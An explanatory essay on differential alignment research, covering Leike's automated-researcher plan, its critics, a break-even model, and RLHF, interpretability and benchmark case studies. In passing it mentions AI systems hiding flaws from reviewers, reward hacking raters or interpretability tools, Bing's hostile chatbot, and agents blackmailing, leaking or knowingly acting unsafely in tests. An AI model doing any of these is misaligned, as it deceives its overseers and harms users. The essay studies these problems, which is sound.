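# Choosing research that helps AI alignment more than AI capabilities when no single actor can fix the choice

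## The proposal to favour alignment work and the objection to it

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what their developers or users intend, including when people cannot check the result directly. Capabilities research is work on making AI systems able to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply. The two overlap in their methods and often in their results, so some alignment researchers worry that their own work brings dangerous AI closer. One answer is that they can work on problems whose solutions would help alignment more than capabilities. Critics reply that no single researcher, company or government can enforce such a choice, because somebody else can do whatever one of them declines to do with a tool or a finding.

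Statements of what alignment means differ mainly over whose wishes count. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) aimed for AI that is aligned with human values and follows human intent. The two can conflict, since a user may intend something that most people consider wrong. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) refer to goals that match human values or interests, including those of the developers. They add that AI companies still have no clear method for training a model that reliably pursues the goals its developers intend. For the dispute over research priorities, the narrower standard of following intent is enough.

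The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers increase AI capabilities by training larger models, refining models after their initial training, and letting them use more computing power while they work out an answer.

Most of this happens at frontier laboratories, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold for a model's size or training compute. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) counts a system as frontier if it matches or exceeds today's most advanced models. A company can therefore drop out of the group if it stops improving its models, and any list of the companies whose choices matter will go out of date.

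### A system just aligned enough to help

In March 2022, Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, set out a much-debated version of the proposal on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He argued for a "minimal viable product" for alignment, borrowing the start-up term for the simplest version of a product that does its job. He reasoned that people may never find a complete solution to alignment by themselves, and may not have to. If they can build one AI system that is aligned well enough and capable enough to speed up alignment research, it can help them align a more capable successor, which can help align the next. In 2022 the field had more promising projects than people to pursue them. Such a system, now usually called an automated alignment researcher, would let an organisation use money and computing power to make progress on alignment.

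That August, Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu presented the idea as part of OpenAI's official approach. OpenAI planned to train AI systems with human feedback, train others to help people judge AI output, and then train AI systems to do alignment research, until they could take over nearly all of the mental work involved. OpenAI listed as a limitation that the least capable models that can help with alignment might already be too dangerous to use unless properly aligned.

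In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) explained why he thought the target was modest. An automated alignment researcher would not need to know much about biology or physics, use the internet, keep a lasting memory or set its own goals. It could even fail to mention flaws it had noticed, provided people had another way to find them. It also would not have to compete for customers, so a high alignment tax (the performance, money or time a developer gives up to make a system more aligned) would matter less than for a commercial product.

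People would still have to check the output, but he expected checking to be easier than producing it. One of his examples was NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet reviewing committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. He granted that this is only a hint that the same is true of alignment research, and that a system trying to hide a flaw from its reviewers could make their job much harder. He has since said, in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because models are not yet really superhuman.

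Leike acknowledged a drawback of the plan from the start. In March 2022 he thought it plausible that a system very close in design to the one he wanted would speed up AI progress faster than alignment progress. He described his team's daily alignment work as mostly ordinary machine-learning research: looking at data, writing code, training models and looking at plots. A system that can do most of that for an alignment team can do it for any other team. By the time such a system exists, automated researchers may already be making AI more capable rapidly, and alignment would have very little time to catch up.

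### Leike's answers

His December post offered four answers to this objection. One was that automated machine-learning research will happen anyway, since researchers are bound to try it as soon as it becomes feasible. If so, an alignment team that builds the same thing adds little to the danger. This forecast has held up well, at least for the hands-on part of research. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures, according to which its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged as of November 2026, while people still set the higher-level directions.

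But "anyway" does not specify a time. One reader in the forum thread *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach* also asked why a safety team should work on the automated researcher if others will build it regardless, rather than on something specific to safety, such as interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). If others would not build it well enough without the safety team, then the team's effort does speed up capabilities.

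Leike also expected automation to make alignment research and machine-learning research fungible, so that the same computer chips could serve either. Whenever alignment techniques looked inadequate, a laboratory could use more chips to improve them, and asking for more chips is much easier than asking colleagues to stop doing something they are excited about. Developers would also have a motive to do this, since each wants AI aligned with its own wishes. But a laboratory that can easily shift chips into alignment can shift them out just as easily.

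The most important answer for choosing research is that alignment teams can focus on tasks "differentially useful" to alignment, meaning tasks that help alignment enough, relative to capabilities, to leave it further ahead than it would otherwise have been. His candidates are tasks that clarify which concepts, formalisms and approaches are right, which should help alignment more because its fundamentals are much less settled than those of machine learning. He added that better prioritisation could make alignment work far more effective even without any automation of the engineering. But prioritisation is also the part of the work he would least like to entrust to models whose alignment is in doubt.

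He also answered that computing power drives progress in machine learning more than research does, so faster research would add less to capabilities than people fear. He cited past trends in which the compute used in AI doubled about every 3.4 months, while efficiency doubled every 16 months. At those rates, compute grows about 26-fold in the time efficiency takes to double. He gave the argument little weight because the trend might not continue and someone might discover a design that replaces the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

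That caution looks right. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, though using more compute for that training still helps. A reader in the same forum thread, who thought new concepts mattered a good deal compared with scale, concluded that research tools would do more harm than good if they reached alignment and capabilities researchers equally.

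### The six steps

Around the same time Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on alignment, praised OpenAI for publishing a plan and disagreed with the plan itself. Through a colleague's post, *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, they invited readers to write critiques of their own. One reader answered on 30 December 2022 by breaking the plan into six steps, each of which has to succeed:

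1. OpenAI builds language models that can help with alignment research.
2. It uses them mainly for that purpose, and slows or stops capabilities research when necessary.
3. It has a way to judge the alignment strategies that the models propose.
4. It can tell when a more powerful assistant would be safe to build, and has policies that keep anyone from building one sooner.
5. Once it has a very powerful and aligned system, it uses the system to bring the period of acute risk to an end.
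6. It knows how to use such AI for humanity's benefit after that, or at least how to work out what the benefit would be.

OpenAI would have to get through the first five before any other actor built an unaligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do).

The critic thought OpenAI had dealt adequately with building the assistant, had left it unclear how to judge the assistant's proposals, and had not addressed the decision to scale up or anything after it. The critic called OpenAI's treatment of using the assistant mainly for alignment "inadequate", because OpenAI had stated the intention without explaining how it would slow capabilities research if necessary or shift the existing balance between capabilities and alignment research.

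A failure at the second step would be more serious than the blanks further down the list, because the blanks leave the plan unfinished, while this failure would make it work against its own purpose. If an assistant that can do general machine-learning research goes mostly to capabilities teams, it will produce the speed-up that Leike hoped to outweigh. The critic estimated that OpenAI had about 100 researchers working mainly on capabilities and 30 working mainly on alignment, and asked whether an assistant that tripled productivity would simply perpetuate that balance. If it did, OpenAI would have the equivalent of 300 capabilities researchers and 90 alignment researchers, which is the same ratio but a gap three times as wide. Whether alignment would be worse off depends on how much work of each kind remains, which head counts cannot settle. But tripling both groups' productivity does not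 in itself favour alignment, and someone would have to decide to change the split.

The critic expected that, by default, commercial incentives and competition would push the split further towards capabilities. The critic agreed with Leike that it is easier to ask for compute than for restraint, but doubted that this would help much, because once a lab had a general-purpose assistant, somebody would still have to ask colleagues not to use it for capabilities. The critic conceded that alignment may depend more on theoretical insight and less on rapid experiment, so a system that is better at alignment research than at capabilities research is conceivable.

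A commenter on the challenge reached a similar conclusion by considering three possibilities. The assistants might be useful only for alignment, which seemed unlikely. They might be general and OpenAI might restrict them to alignment, but the track record so far gave little reason to expect that. Or everyone might use them for everything and there might still be enough time for alignment, in which case people could presumably solve the problem without the assistants.

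### Who does the choosing

Leike and his critics were partly talking about different choices. A researcher can choose a problem to work on right away. The six steps concern how a company uses its staff and machines. Whether alignment keeps up with capabilities depends on everyone's combined actions, which nobody chooses. Locking in a choice of research priorities means making it last over time and regardless of what other actors do, and what this requires differs in each case.

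A researcher makes this choice by picking a project. Fixing the choice would mean staying with the project when managers, funding or fashions change, and also preventing the results from helping capabilities more than alignment once other people use them. A stubborn researcher can do much of the first but has little control over the second after publication.

A laboratory has locked in how it divides its effort if the division survives new leadership, pressure for revenue and a competitor's next release. In 2023, OpenAI committed 20% of the compute it had secured so far to aligning superintelligence, with the goal of solving the problem by mid-2027, as Leike explained on the AXRP podcast (*Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023). Because the commitment covered only compute already secured, the company could keep it while buying more chips and letting alignment's share of the total shrink. Staff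 numbers have also become a poor measure of a laboratory's priorities. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour as of November 2026, so what the agents work on now matters more than which team has the most people. They also expect that companies may soon let agents decide which research questions to pursue, in which case a laboratory's priorities would hold only as far as the agents followed them.

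The field's total is the balance between alignment and capabilities work across every laboratory, university and government programme, including newcomers. It is locked in only if it holds when one participant changes course, so that capabilities work does not move to another laboratory when one gives it up. The critic of December 2022 cited estimates that about 300 people worked full-time on alignment worldwide and that capabilities received roughly 1,000 times as much funding as safety. These figures are old and were rough at the time. If they were right, doubling OpenAI's alignment team would have added about a tenth to the number of alignment researchers worldwide and hardly changed the imbalance in funding.

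### The proposal as four premises

With the levels separated, the proposal comes down to four premises:

1. Some research tasks are differentially useful to alignment.
2. People can recognise those tasks in advance.
3. Those who control research effort will keep it on those tasks.
4. The benefit survives what rivals do.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to show that a single researcher or laboratory can choose work that it has good reason to expect will help alignment more than capabilities. Showing that the whole field will favour alignment, and that alignment will end up further along as a result, also requires premises 3 and 4. People often defend this claim about the field with arguments that support only the claim about a single actor.

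Leike's remarks on conceptual work are an argument for premise 1. His post also gives reason to doubt premise 2, because he observed that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress. The immaturity that makes this work valuable also makes its quality hard to judge. For premise 3, Leike relied on every developer's interest in having AI that is aligned with that developer. The critic accepted that developers have this interest but pointed out that their other interests, such as revenue, can outweigh it.

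Premise 4 gets the least support, and the argument that automated research will happen anyway makes it harder to defend. If rivals are going to automate machine-learning research whatever OpenAI does, OpenAI's assistant adds less to the danger. But those rivals will also be speeding up capabilities, and the extra alignment work has to be valuable enough to offset that too.

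## What it means for research to help alignment more than capabilities

Whether extra alignment work can offset faster capabilities progress depends on how much a project adds to each and how fast each is already advancing. The idea is older than today's language models and comes from a debate about dangerous technologies that nobody can reliably ban.

### Changing the order of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought it was probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential, at least while the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal for self-replicating machines that can survive in the wild. Because people have more influence over how quickly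 technologies develop, and potentially over their order, Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. In biotechnology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

Nielsen (2024) traces the term to Bostrom's paper but notes that the concept is older. Sandberg suggests in *Differential Technology Development* that the concept may go back to the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States period. They spread knowledge of defensive warfare in the hope of making wars of aggression impractical.

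In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed a "technological completion conjecture" that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. The conjecture helps explain the interest in the order and timing of new capabilities. On this view, funding one field rather than another can bring some capabilities sooner, but the neglected ones still arrive eventually, either by an indirect route or because general progress has made them so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

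Bostrom described two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too hard to reach even with endless effort, or people might never develop something they could have. He also pointed out that having a capability does not determine whether or how people will use it.

The history of bans gives the conjecture some support. Sandberg found that bans tend to work when a technology needs large and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one authority makes the decision. They tend to fail when the technology is cheap and easy to spread, the incentives are strong, and many parties are involved. None of the bans he reviewed was fully effective. American export controls on encryption in the 1990s failed largely because code is easy to move. AI falls in between, since training a frontier model takes very large data centres, but research findings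 spread about as easily as code.

The conjecture also implies that people will eventually find a way to align very capable AI, if one exists and research continues. But an AI catastrophe could end that research, so it matters a great deal whether the solution or the catastrophe comes first. As a historical example of how much order can matter, Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks the reverse order would have prevented enormous epidemics in the Americas.

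In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) restated Bostrom's idea for research funders, regulators and companies. They proposed looking across a set of technologies for ways to reduce a specific risk by changing when innovations arrive relative to one another. Besides delaying the risky technology, people can advance a defence against it, a safer substitute, or a safety technology, which Sandberg defines as one that changes the risky technology itself. His example is carbon capture on a fossil-fuel power plant. In a forum post announcing the paper, *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, the group also saw merit in treating methods and institutional design as technologies. The principle would then cover most alignment research.

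Alignment is a safety technology under this classification, but it is hard to advance separately from capabilities. An alignment technique becomes part of the AI system and may make it more useful, whereas a vaccine does not improve the virus it protects against.

Sandbrink and colleagues say the approach is practical only if someone can anticipate what a technology will do and someone can change its timing. They concluded that both are "sometimes viable". In the original abstract of *Differential technology development* (2022), they also held that the approach can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. If true, that would be welcome given the Collingridge dilemma, cited by Sandberg, that people rarely know about a technology when they could influence it most.

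### The break-even ratio

This leaves open how much alignment progress would offset a given amount of capabilities progress. Bostrom called developments that advance offence and defence equally "neutral" for security, except in the hands of countries "we identify as responsible". A simple model gives a more exact answer for alignment.

Suppose that alignment advances by *a* points a year and capabilities by *c* points a year, both starting from zero, and that AI becomes dangerous once capabilities reach a level *C*. Capabilities reach that level after *C/c* years, by which time alignment has reached *aC/c*.

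Now suppose somebody completes a project that adds *x* points to alignment and *y* points to capabilities. Ordinary progress has only *C − y* points left to cover, so danger arrives after *(C − y)/c* years. Alignment at that moment is

*a(C − y)/c + x = aC/c + x − (a/c)y*

The project therefore changes the level of alignment at the moment of danger by *x − (a/c)y*. The second term is subtracted because the project shortens the remaining time by *y/c* years, and everyone else would have added *a* points of alignment in each of those years. The project leaves alignment further ahead if *x/y* is greater than the break-even ratio, *a/c*. Work above that ratio is differentially useful. When people do the work for the sake of alignment, the capabilities gain *y* is its spillover.

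Let *a* = 5, *c* = 20 and *C* = 100. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The break-even ratio is then 5/20, or 0.25. The table compares a balanced project, which adds as much to alignment as to capabilities, with a lopsided one, which adds mostly to capabilities.

| | Added to alignment (*x*) | Added to capabilities (*y*) | Danger arrives after | Alignment at that point |
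|---|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 0 | 0 | 5 years | 25 |
| Balanced project | 4 | 4 | 4.8 years | 28 |
| Lopsided project | 1 | 8 | 4.6 years | 24 |

The balanced project contributes 4 points of alignment but takes away a fifth of a year, in which other people would have produced 1 point. The lopsided project contributes 1 point and takes away time in which they would have produced 2.

### What passes the test

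Research can be worth doing even if it also speeds up capabilities. A researcher who turned down the balanced project for that reason would leave alignment 3 points lower when danger arrived. The project's alignment gain is 4, so it would remain worthwhile until its spillover into capabilities reached 16.

People often apply a stricter standard than this. They ask that a project be "more useful for alignment than for capabilities", which means *x* must be greater than *y*. The balanced project fails that test because its *x* and *y* are equal. A project that adds 2 points to alignment and 4 to capabilities also fails, yet it leaves alignment 1 point further ahead. Requiring *x* to exceed *y* is stricter than break-even whenever alignment is advancing more slowly than capabilities on the same scale. So evidence that an alignment technique did more for capabilities than for alignment doesn't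 establish that it did harm, though defending the technique still takes more than evidence that it helped alignment.

The model gives a different result for tools that speed up research in both fields. Suppose an AI assistant triples both rates, so that alignment advances by 15 points a year and capabilities by 60. Danger then arrives after 20 months instead of five years, with alignment at 25 points either way. This scenario worried the critic of OpenAI's six steps. Speeding up both fields by the same proportion is neutral in Bostrom's sense, at least for the level of alignment, though adding the same number of points to each would help the slower field.

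Strangely, the test also gets easier to pass as alignment research gets slower. If almost nobody is working on alignment, losing a month means losing almost no alignment work, so nearly any project that helps alignment will pass, however much it helps capabilities. Someone could therefore cite the field's neglect to excuse almost anything.

But the excuse relies on today's rates. The rates that matter are those just before danger arrives, because that is the time a project takes away. If alignment research has sped up to 15 points a year by then, with capabilities research still at 20, the break-even ratio is 0.75. The project that adds 2 points to alignment and 4 to capabilities then loses 3 points of alignment research and leaves the field 1 point behind. Anyone who expects alignment research to become much more productive should therefore be more reluctant to give up time, unless capabilities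 research speeds up just as much. AI systems may be doing most of the research in both fields by then, in which case the ratio will depend largely on which work companies assign them.

### Estimating the quantities

There is no standard measure of *x* or *y*. Benchmarks measure particular capabilities, but a ten-point gain on one may mean much less than the same gain on another, and alignment has no agreed scale. Any claim that a project adds more to alignment than to capabilities, or the reverse, therefore assumes some way to convert between the two.

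Writing the test as *x/a* greater than *y/c* removes part of this problem, because each side is then a length of time. The balanced project is worth 0.8 years of ordinary alignment progress and 0.2 years of ordinary capabilities progress, while the lopsided one is worth 0.2 and 0.4. A research team can ask how many months it is saving each field without needing a common unit. It still needs some idea of what a normal month of alignment progress looks like, which is hard to settle given the disagreement Leike described over conceptual work.

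How much a project helps alignment depends on how alignment will eventually work, so two people could agree about every result in a paper and still disagree about its value. Someone who expects interpretability to be essential will rate an interpretability project highly, while someone who thinks it is a dead end will rate the same project near zero. The same improvement may also be counted twice. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably gets it to do what users intend and also lets it complete more tasks, so it may count as progress in both alignment and capabilities.

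Both quantities should include only what the project changes. Suppose another laboratory would have made the same capabilities discovery in year three, and danger arrives in year five. Making the discovery in year one may not bring danger forward at all. It will bring danger forward if people build on the discovery in the meantime, or if the other laboratory uses the time it saved for something else. A researcher who discounts the capabilities spillover for this reason should also discount alignment findings that somebody else was about to make.

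Delays can reverse the result. Suppose the balanced project's capabilities gain is available immediately, but other researchers need until late in the fifth year to make its alignment finding usable. Danger arrives after 4.8 years, before the finding is ready, and alignment is at 24 instead of 28, which is worse than doing nothing. Conceptual work seems especially prone to such delays because new foundations take time to build on, while companies can often put a training improvement into their next model.

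Uncertainty about spillover is also easy to underestimate. Suppose each project in a line of work adds 1 point to alignment. Nine projects in ten have no spillover, but the tenth leads to a breakthrough that adds 40 points to capabilities. At the original rates, those 40 points offset all 10 points of alignment that the ten projects gained, so the line of work only breaks even. A researcher who judged it by a typical project would think it was completely safe.

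In the model, every point of alignment also has equal value. If a safe outcome requires at least 27 points, the balanced project's 28 is enough and 25 is not. If it requires 60, neither is enough, and a small gain could do harm by making an unsafe system look fit to release.

These inputs are too poor for the formula to rank two projects with similar scores. It is more useful for checking how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the decision. The balanced project would still be worth doing if its spillover were three times the estimate, but not if it were five times, and an error that large is quite possible for a project that has not started.

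### Work that needs calendar time

More fundamentally, the model omits all preparation for dangerous AI other than alignment research, and some of that preparation does not speed up when research does.

Negotiation between governments is the clearest case of work that would not go three times as fast if a tool tripled a machine-learning team's output. Bostrom described consensus among nation states as time-consuming, difficult and in many instances impossible. He also warned that a ban by most countries might add little safety if a few less scrupulous ones went ahead. Legislatures also need time to pass laws, and regulators need time to hire staff and learn how to inspect a data centre.

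Even the "neutral" speed-up is a serious loss for people whose work depends on calendar time. When the AI assistant tripled both rates, alignment still reached 25, but the time left before danger shrank from 60 months to 20, leaving them 40 fewer months to work.

The break-even ratio can account for some of this. Suppose work of this kind adds *g* points of safety a year, on the same scale as alignment, whatever the researchers do. Losing a year then means losing *a + g* points, and the ratio rises to *(a + g)/c*. With *g* equal to 5, it doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. The balanced project is still 2 points ahead, but the project that adds 2 and 4 only breaks even.

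Even this adjustment may understate the harm of speeding up capabilities, because an agreement often gives little protection until it is in force. The balanced project brings danger forward by about ten weeks. An agreement that would have taken effect a month before danger arrived would now take effect about six weeks after, and 3 extra points of alignment might not make up for that. The people running the project would probably not notice this harm, since it affects the work of negotiators they have never met.

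But extra time helps only if people use it, and governments may not negotiate seriously until AI is capable enough to alarm them. Delay can also be dangerous. In 2002 Bostrom himself thought it desirable to get superintelligence early, because people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and because it could help with other threats, such as nanotechnology weapons. On that view some of the lost time is a benefit, and *g* could even be negative. Someone who thinks an enforceable agreement is achievable will set *g* much higher, and will turn down projects that an equally careful alignment researcher who doesn't think so would accept.

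## Which past alignment research also advanced capabilities

To use the break-even ratio, a researcher has to estimate a project's spillover beforehand. Two lines of alignment work are old enough to show how well people make such estimates: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which nearly every leading developer now uses, and interpretability.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

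RLHF trains a model on people's judgments of its output. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula. A precise definition of a helpful answer doesn't exist, but most people can say which of two answers helps them more. The method has three stages:

1. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one.
2. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each output a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores so that the probability of people preferring output A to output B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)). An output that leads by one point should win about 73% of the time, and one that leads by three points about 95%.
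3. They then train the original model by trial and error to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021, and in 2023 he published a defence of that work. He thought the simplest plausible route to alignment was for people, perhaps with AI assistance, to evaluate what a model does and train it to do what they rate highly. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to considered human judgments too expensive to train on. He wanted to show that the basic version worked and then move on to the harder problem of supervising work that people can't evaluate unaided.

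OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. A model that has only learned to continue text may respond to a question with more questions. RLHF trains it to answer, and makes it less likely to produce output that embarrasses the company selling it. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after launch.

One critic of Christiano's defence argued that ChatGPT had drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI, in a year when the total was perhaps $200–500 billion, and that RLHF deserved at least half the credit. Christiano gave more weight to the free and convenient chat interface, and to progress since GPT-3 that the public hadn't noticed. He thought a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He guessed that the ChatGPT release had brought powerful AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while the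 critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks.

In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile towards some of its users. Nobody in the debate that followed knew how Microsoft had trained it, but outsiders guessed that it had been trained without RLHF, and the critic took its behaviour as evidence that imitation was no substitute for RLHF. Others replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since older models without RLHF didn't share some of its faults.

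Both estimates cover only RLHF's effect on capabilities. RLHF leaves alignment further ahead if it saved alignment research more time than it saved capabilities research, and a method that later work could build on could easily have saved more than 16 weeks. Christiano argued that proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, need the same ingredients as RLHF, and that researchers learn more from a working system's failures than from predictions about them. Someone who thinks RLHF mostly teaches models to look good to raters will put the alignment gain near zero, so even one week of faster capabilities progress would outweigh it. Christiano accepted that RLHF can reward things that only look good, but thought it also made realistic examples of that failure easier to produce and study.

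Christiano also expected that others would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. The critic objected that people working on RLHF had been justifying it as work that might not otherwise happen. Christiano answered that developing it sooner let alignment researchers start sooner on whatever came next. His position is consistent, but it means the benefit was a head start, and its value depends on how people used the extra time.

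### Interpretability and the design of new models

According to *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2025), mechanistic interpretability aims to understand the computational mechanisms underlying neural networks' capabilities. This could help alignment by letting people check why a model behaves well. A model that gives honest answers may be honest, or it may have learned that raters like honesty when they can check it, and its answers alone may not show which.

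The worry that interpretability research would also help people build more capable models was mostly theoretical until a forum post, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, pointed to *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) as an example. That paper introduced a language-model design called H3.

H3 drew on work on "induction heads" that Anthropic had published earlier that year. These are parts of a transformer that continue patterns. If "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared in a text and the model reaches "Mrs" again, they make "Dalloway" more likely. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) explains that induction heads consist of pairs of attention heads in different layers. When they form during training, the model suddenly gets much better at learning from examples in its prompt.

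H3's designers wanted to replace attention, the mechanism transformers use to look back over a text, because the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. They turned to state space models, which carry a running summary forward and need less computation for long texts. To test whether a replacement kept attention's abilities, they trained small two-layer models on artificial tasks. In the induction head task, a model has to recall what followed a special marker. In associative recall, it has to learn pairs of items from a sequence and supply the missing partner. Each test used only 5,000 training examples, so ruling out a bad idea took little computation.

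*Zoology* (2023) calls the use of interpretability findings to design architectures and learning algorithms "mechanistic design". The associative recall task has since become a popular way to assess promising architectures with little compute, according to *Revisiting associative recall*.

It is less clear how much of this depended on interpretability. *Revisiting associative recall* credits Anthropic's researchers with introducing the recall task, but *Zoology* traces research on associative recall to 1969 and to the Hopfield networks of 1982. If *Zoology* is right, architecture researchers already had the test, and interpretability added a reason to think it mattered for language models. In the debate over H3, one interpretability researcher pointed out that few proposed architectures last, and knew of no interpretability-inspired advance that had contributed to a state-of-the-art model.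 A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* thought a specific suspicion that a finding would raise capabilities might justify withholding it, but saw no reason to treat the whole field as especially likely to raise them.

People who expect laboratories to reuse interpretability research base their argument more on incentives than on H3. A tool that shows how a model works can also show where it is inefficient, and laboratories have good commercial reasons to look for inefficiencies. One critic compared interpretability to the Apollo programme, because landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the Moon required much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city.

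Some of this reuse is now an explicit business plan. Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to use its tools while a model is still learning. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with two Goodfire researchers, presents this as a complement to reverse engineering finished models. Goodfire's *Intentional design* describes breaking a model into parts with known meanings, predicting what a piece of training data would teach it, and intervening to change what it learns. A developer could use this to keep a model from learning flattery, which would be alignment research, but also to help it learn skills that customers will pay for.

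Reusing interpretability tools in training might also make them less useful as a check. If developers train a model using an interpretability tool, the model may learn to look good on that tool's measurements, just as RLHF can teach it to look good to raters. Goodfire similarly warns that if the data requires a concept, blocking the direction that represents it will eventually fail, because the model finds another way to express it. So reuse can reduce the alignment gain as well as increase the spillover.

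### Safety benchmarks that track capabilities

Two cases can't show how common this overlap is. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked more broadly whether models that score well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress.

The researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capabilities benchmarks and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score. Finally, they calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capabilities score and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means they are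 reversed.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
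| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capabilities. For comparison, two capabilities benchmarks correlated at 67.5% on average. A higher score means safer behaviour on every safety benchmark, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

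A benchmark's name and intended purpose were poor guides to whether it correlated with capabilities. Two common measures of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) correlated with accuracy at 95.5% and 20.1%. ANLI, an older test of resistance to deliberately tricky inputs, correlated with capabilities at 81.5%, while newer jailbreak tests had low or negative correlations, although researchers had defended both in similar terms. GPQA was created for experiments in scalable oversight, the supervision of AI on work that people can't easily check. By 2026, Wang, Han and colleagues were using it as one of their two measures of capability in *Safety, or Just Capability?*.

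This kind of correlation shows only that safety scores rise as models become more capable, not that research on the safety property makes models more capable. Researchers could make a given model more truthful without improving it at anything else. A high correlation does suggest that the alignment gain may be smaller than it looks, because bigger models would have brought much of it anyway. Ren and colleagues recommended that safety researchers look for problems that will persist as models grow.

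Later work supports the general warning more than the individual figures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with rankings on capabilities benchmarks than with one another. This agrees with Ren and colleagues' earlier result for ethics but not for bias, where they mostly found low correlations with capabilities. The choice of score probably explains some of the difference. Desai and colleagues found that the accuracy score on BBQ, a popular bias test, behaves more like a reasoning score.

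Refusal was an exception to the correlation with capabilities. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a developer can raise the first score just by making a model more cautious. A benchmark that doesn't correlate with capabilities therefore isn't necessarily a good measure of alignment.

Wang and colleagues found that, for AI agents, the correlation could depend on the scoring rule. One test asks models to judge whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge, but the share of safe records correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16, down from 0.85 in the first nine models tested. On a separate measure, avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, more capable models tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. This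 weakened to −0.16 across 40 models, though the change could be chance. Ren and colleagues tested only 26 models, so their figures deserve similar caution.

Some evidence supports their distinction between knowing what is right and doing it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports several benchmarks on which agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway. It also cites preliminary evidence that more capable models can be easier to attack or more prone to misbehave on their own. Research on what models tend to do therefore seems more likely than research on what they know about ethics to add something that scaling won't.

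### Sorting research by what it studies

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that anyone can sort research by its effects. He thinks "alignment" and "capabilities" make sense mainly as properties of AI systems. Important findings tend to connect subjects in ways that become apparent only during the research. Physicists studying the motions of the stars found laws that also govern objects on Earth, and Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led to principles that apply to all life. By analogy, a real advance in understanding neural networks should have many uses, including making them more capable.

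Ngo adds that researchers disagree about which effects are good because they disagree about how AI could go wrong. He also argues that most machine-learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research, since it improves performance on fairly narrow tasks and is unlikely to generalise very far. If so, counts that treat everyone outside alignment as a capabilities researcher exaggerate the imbalance.

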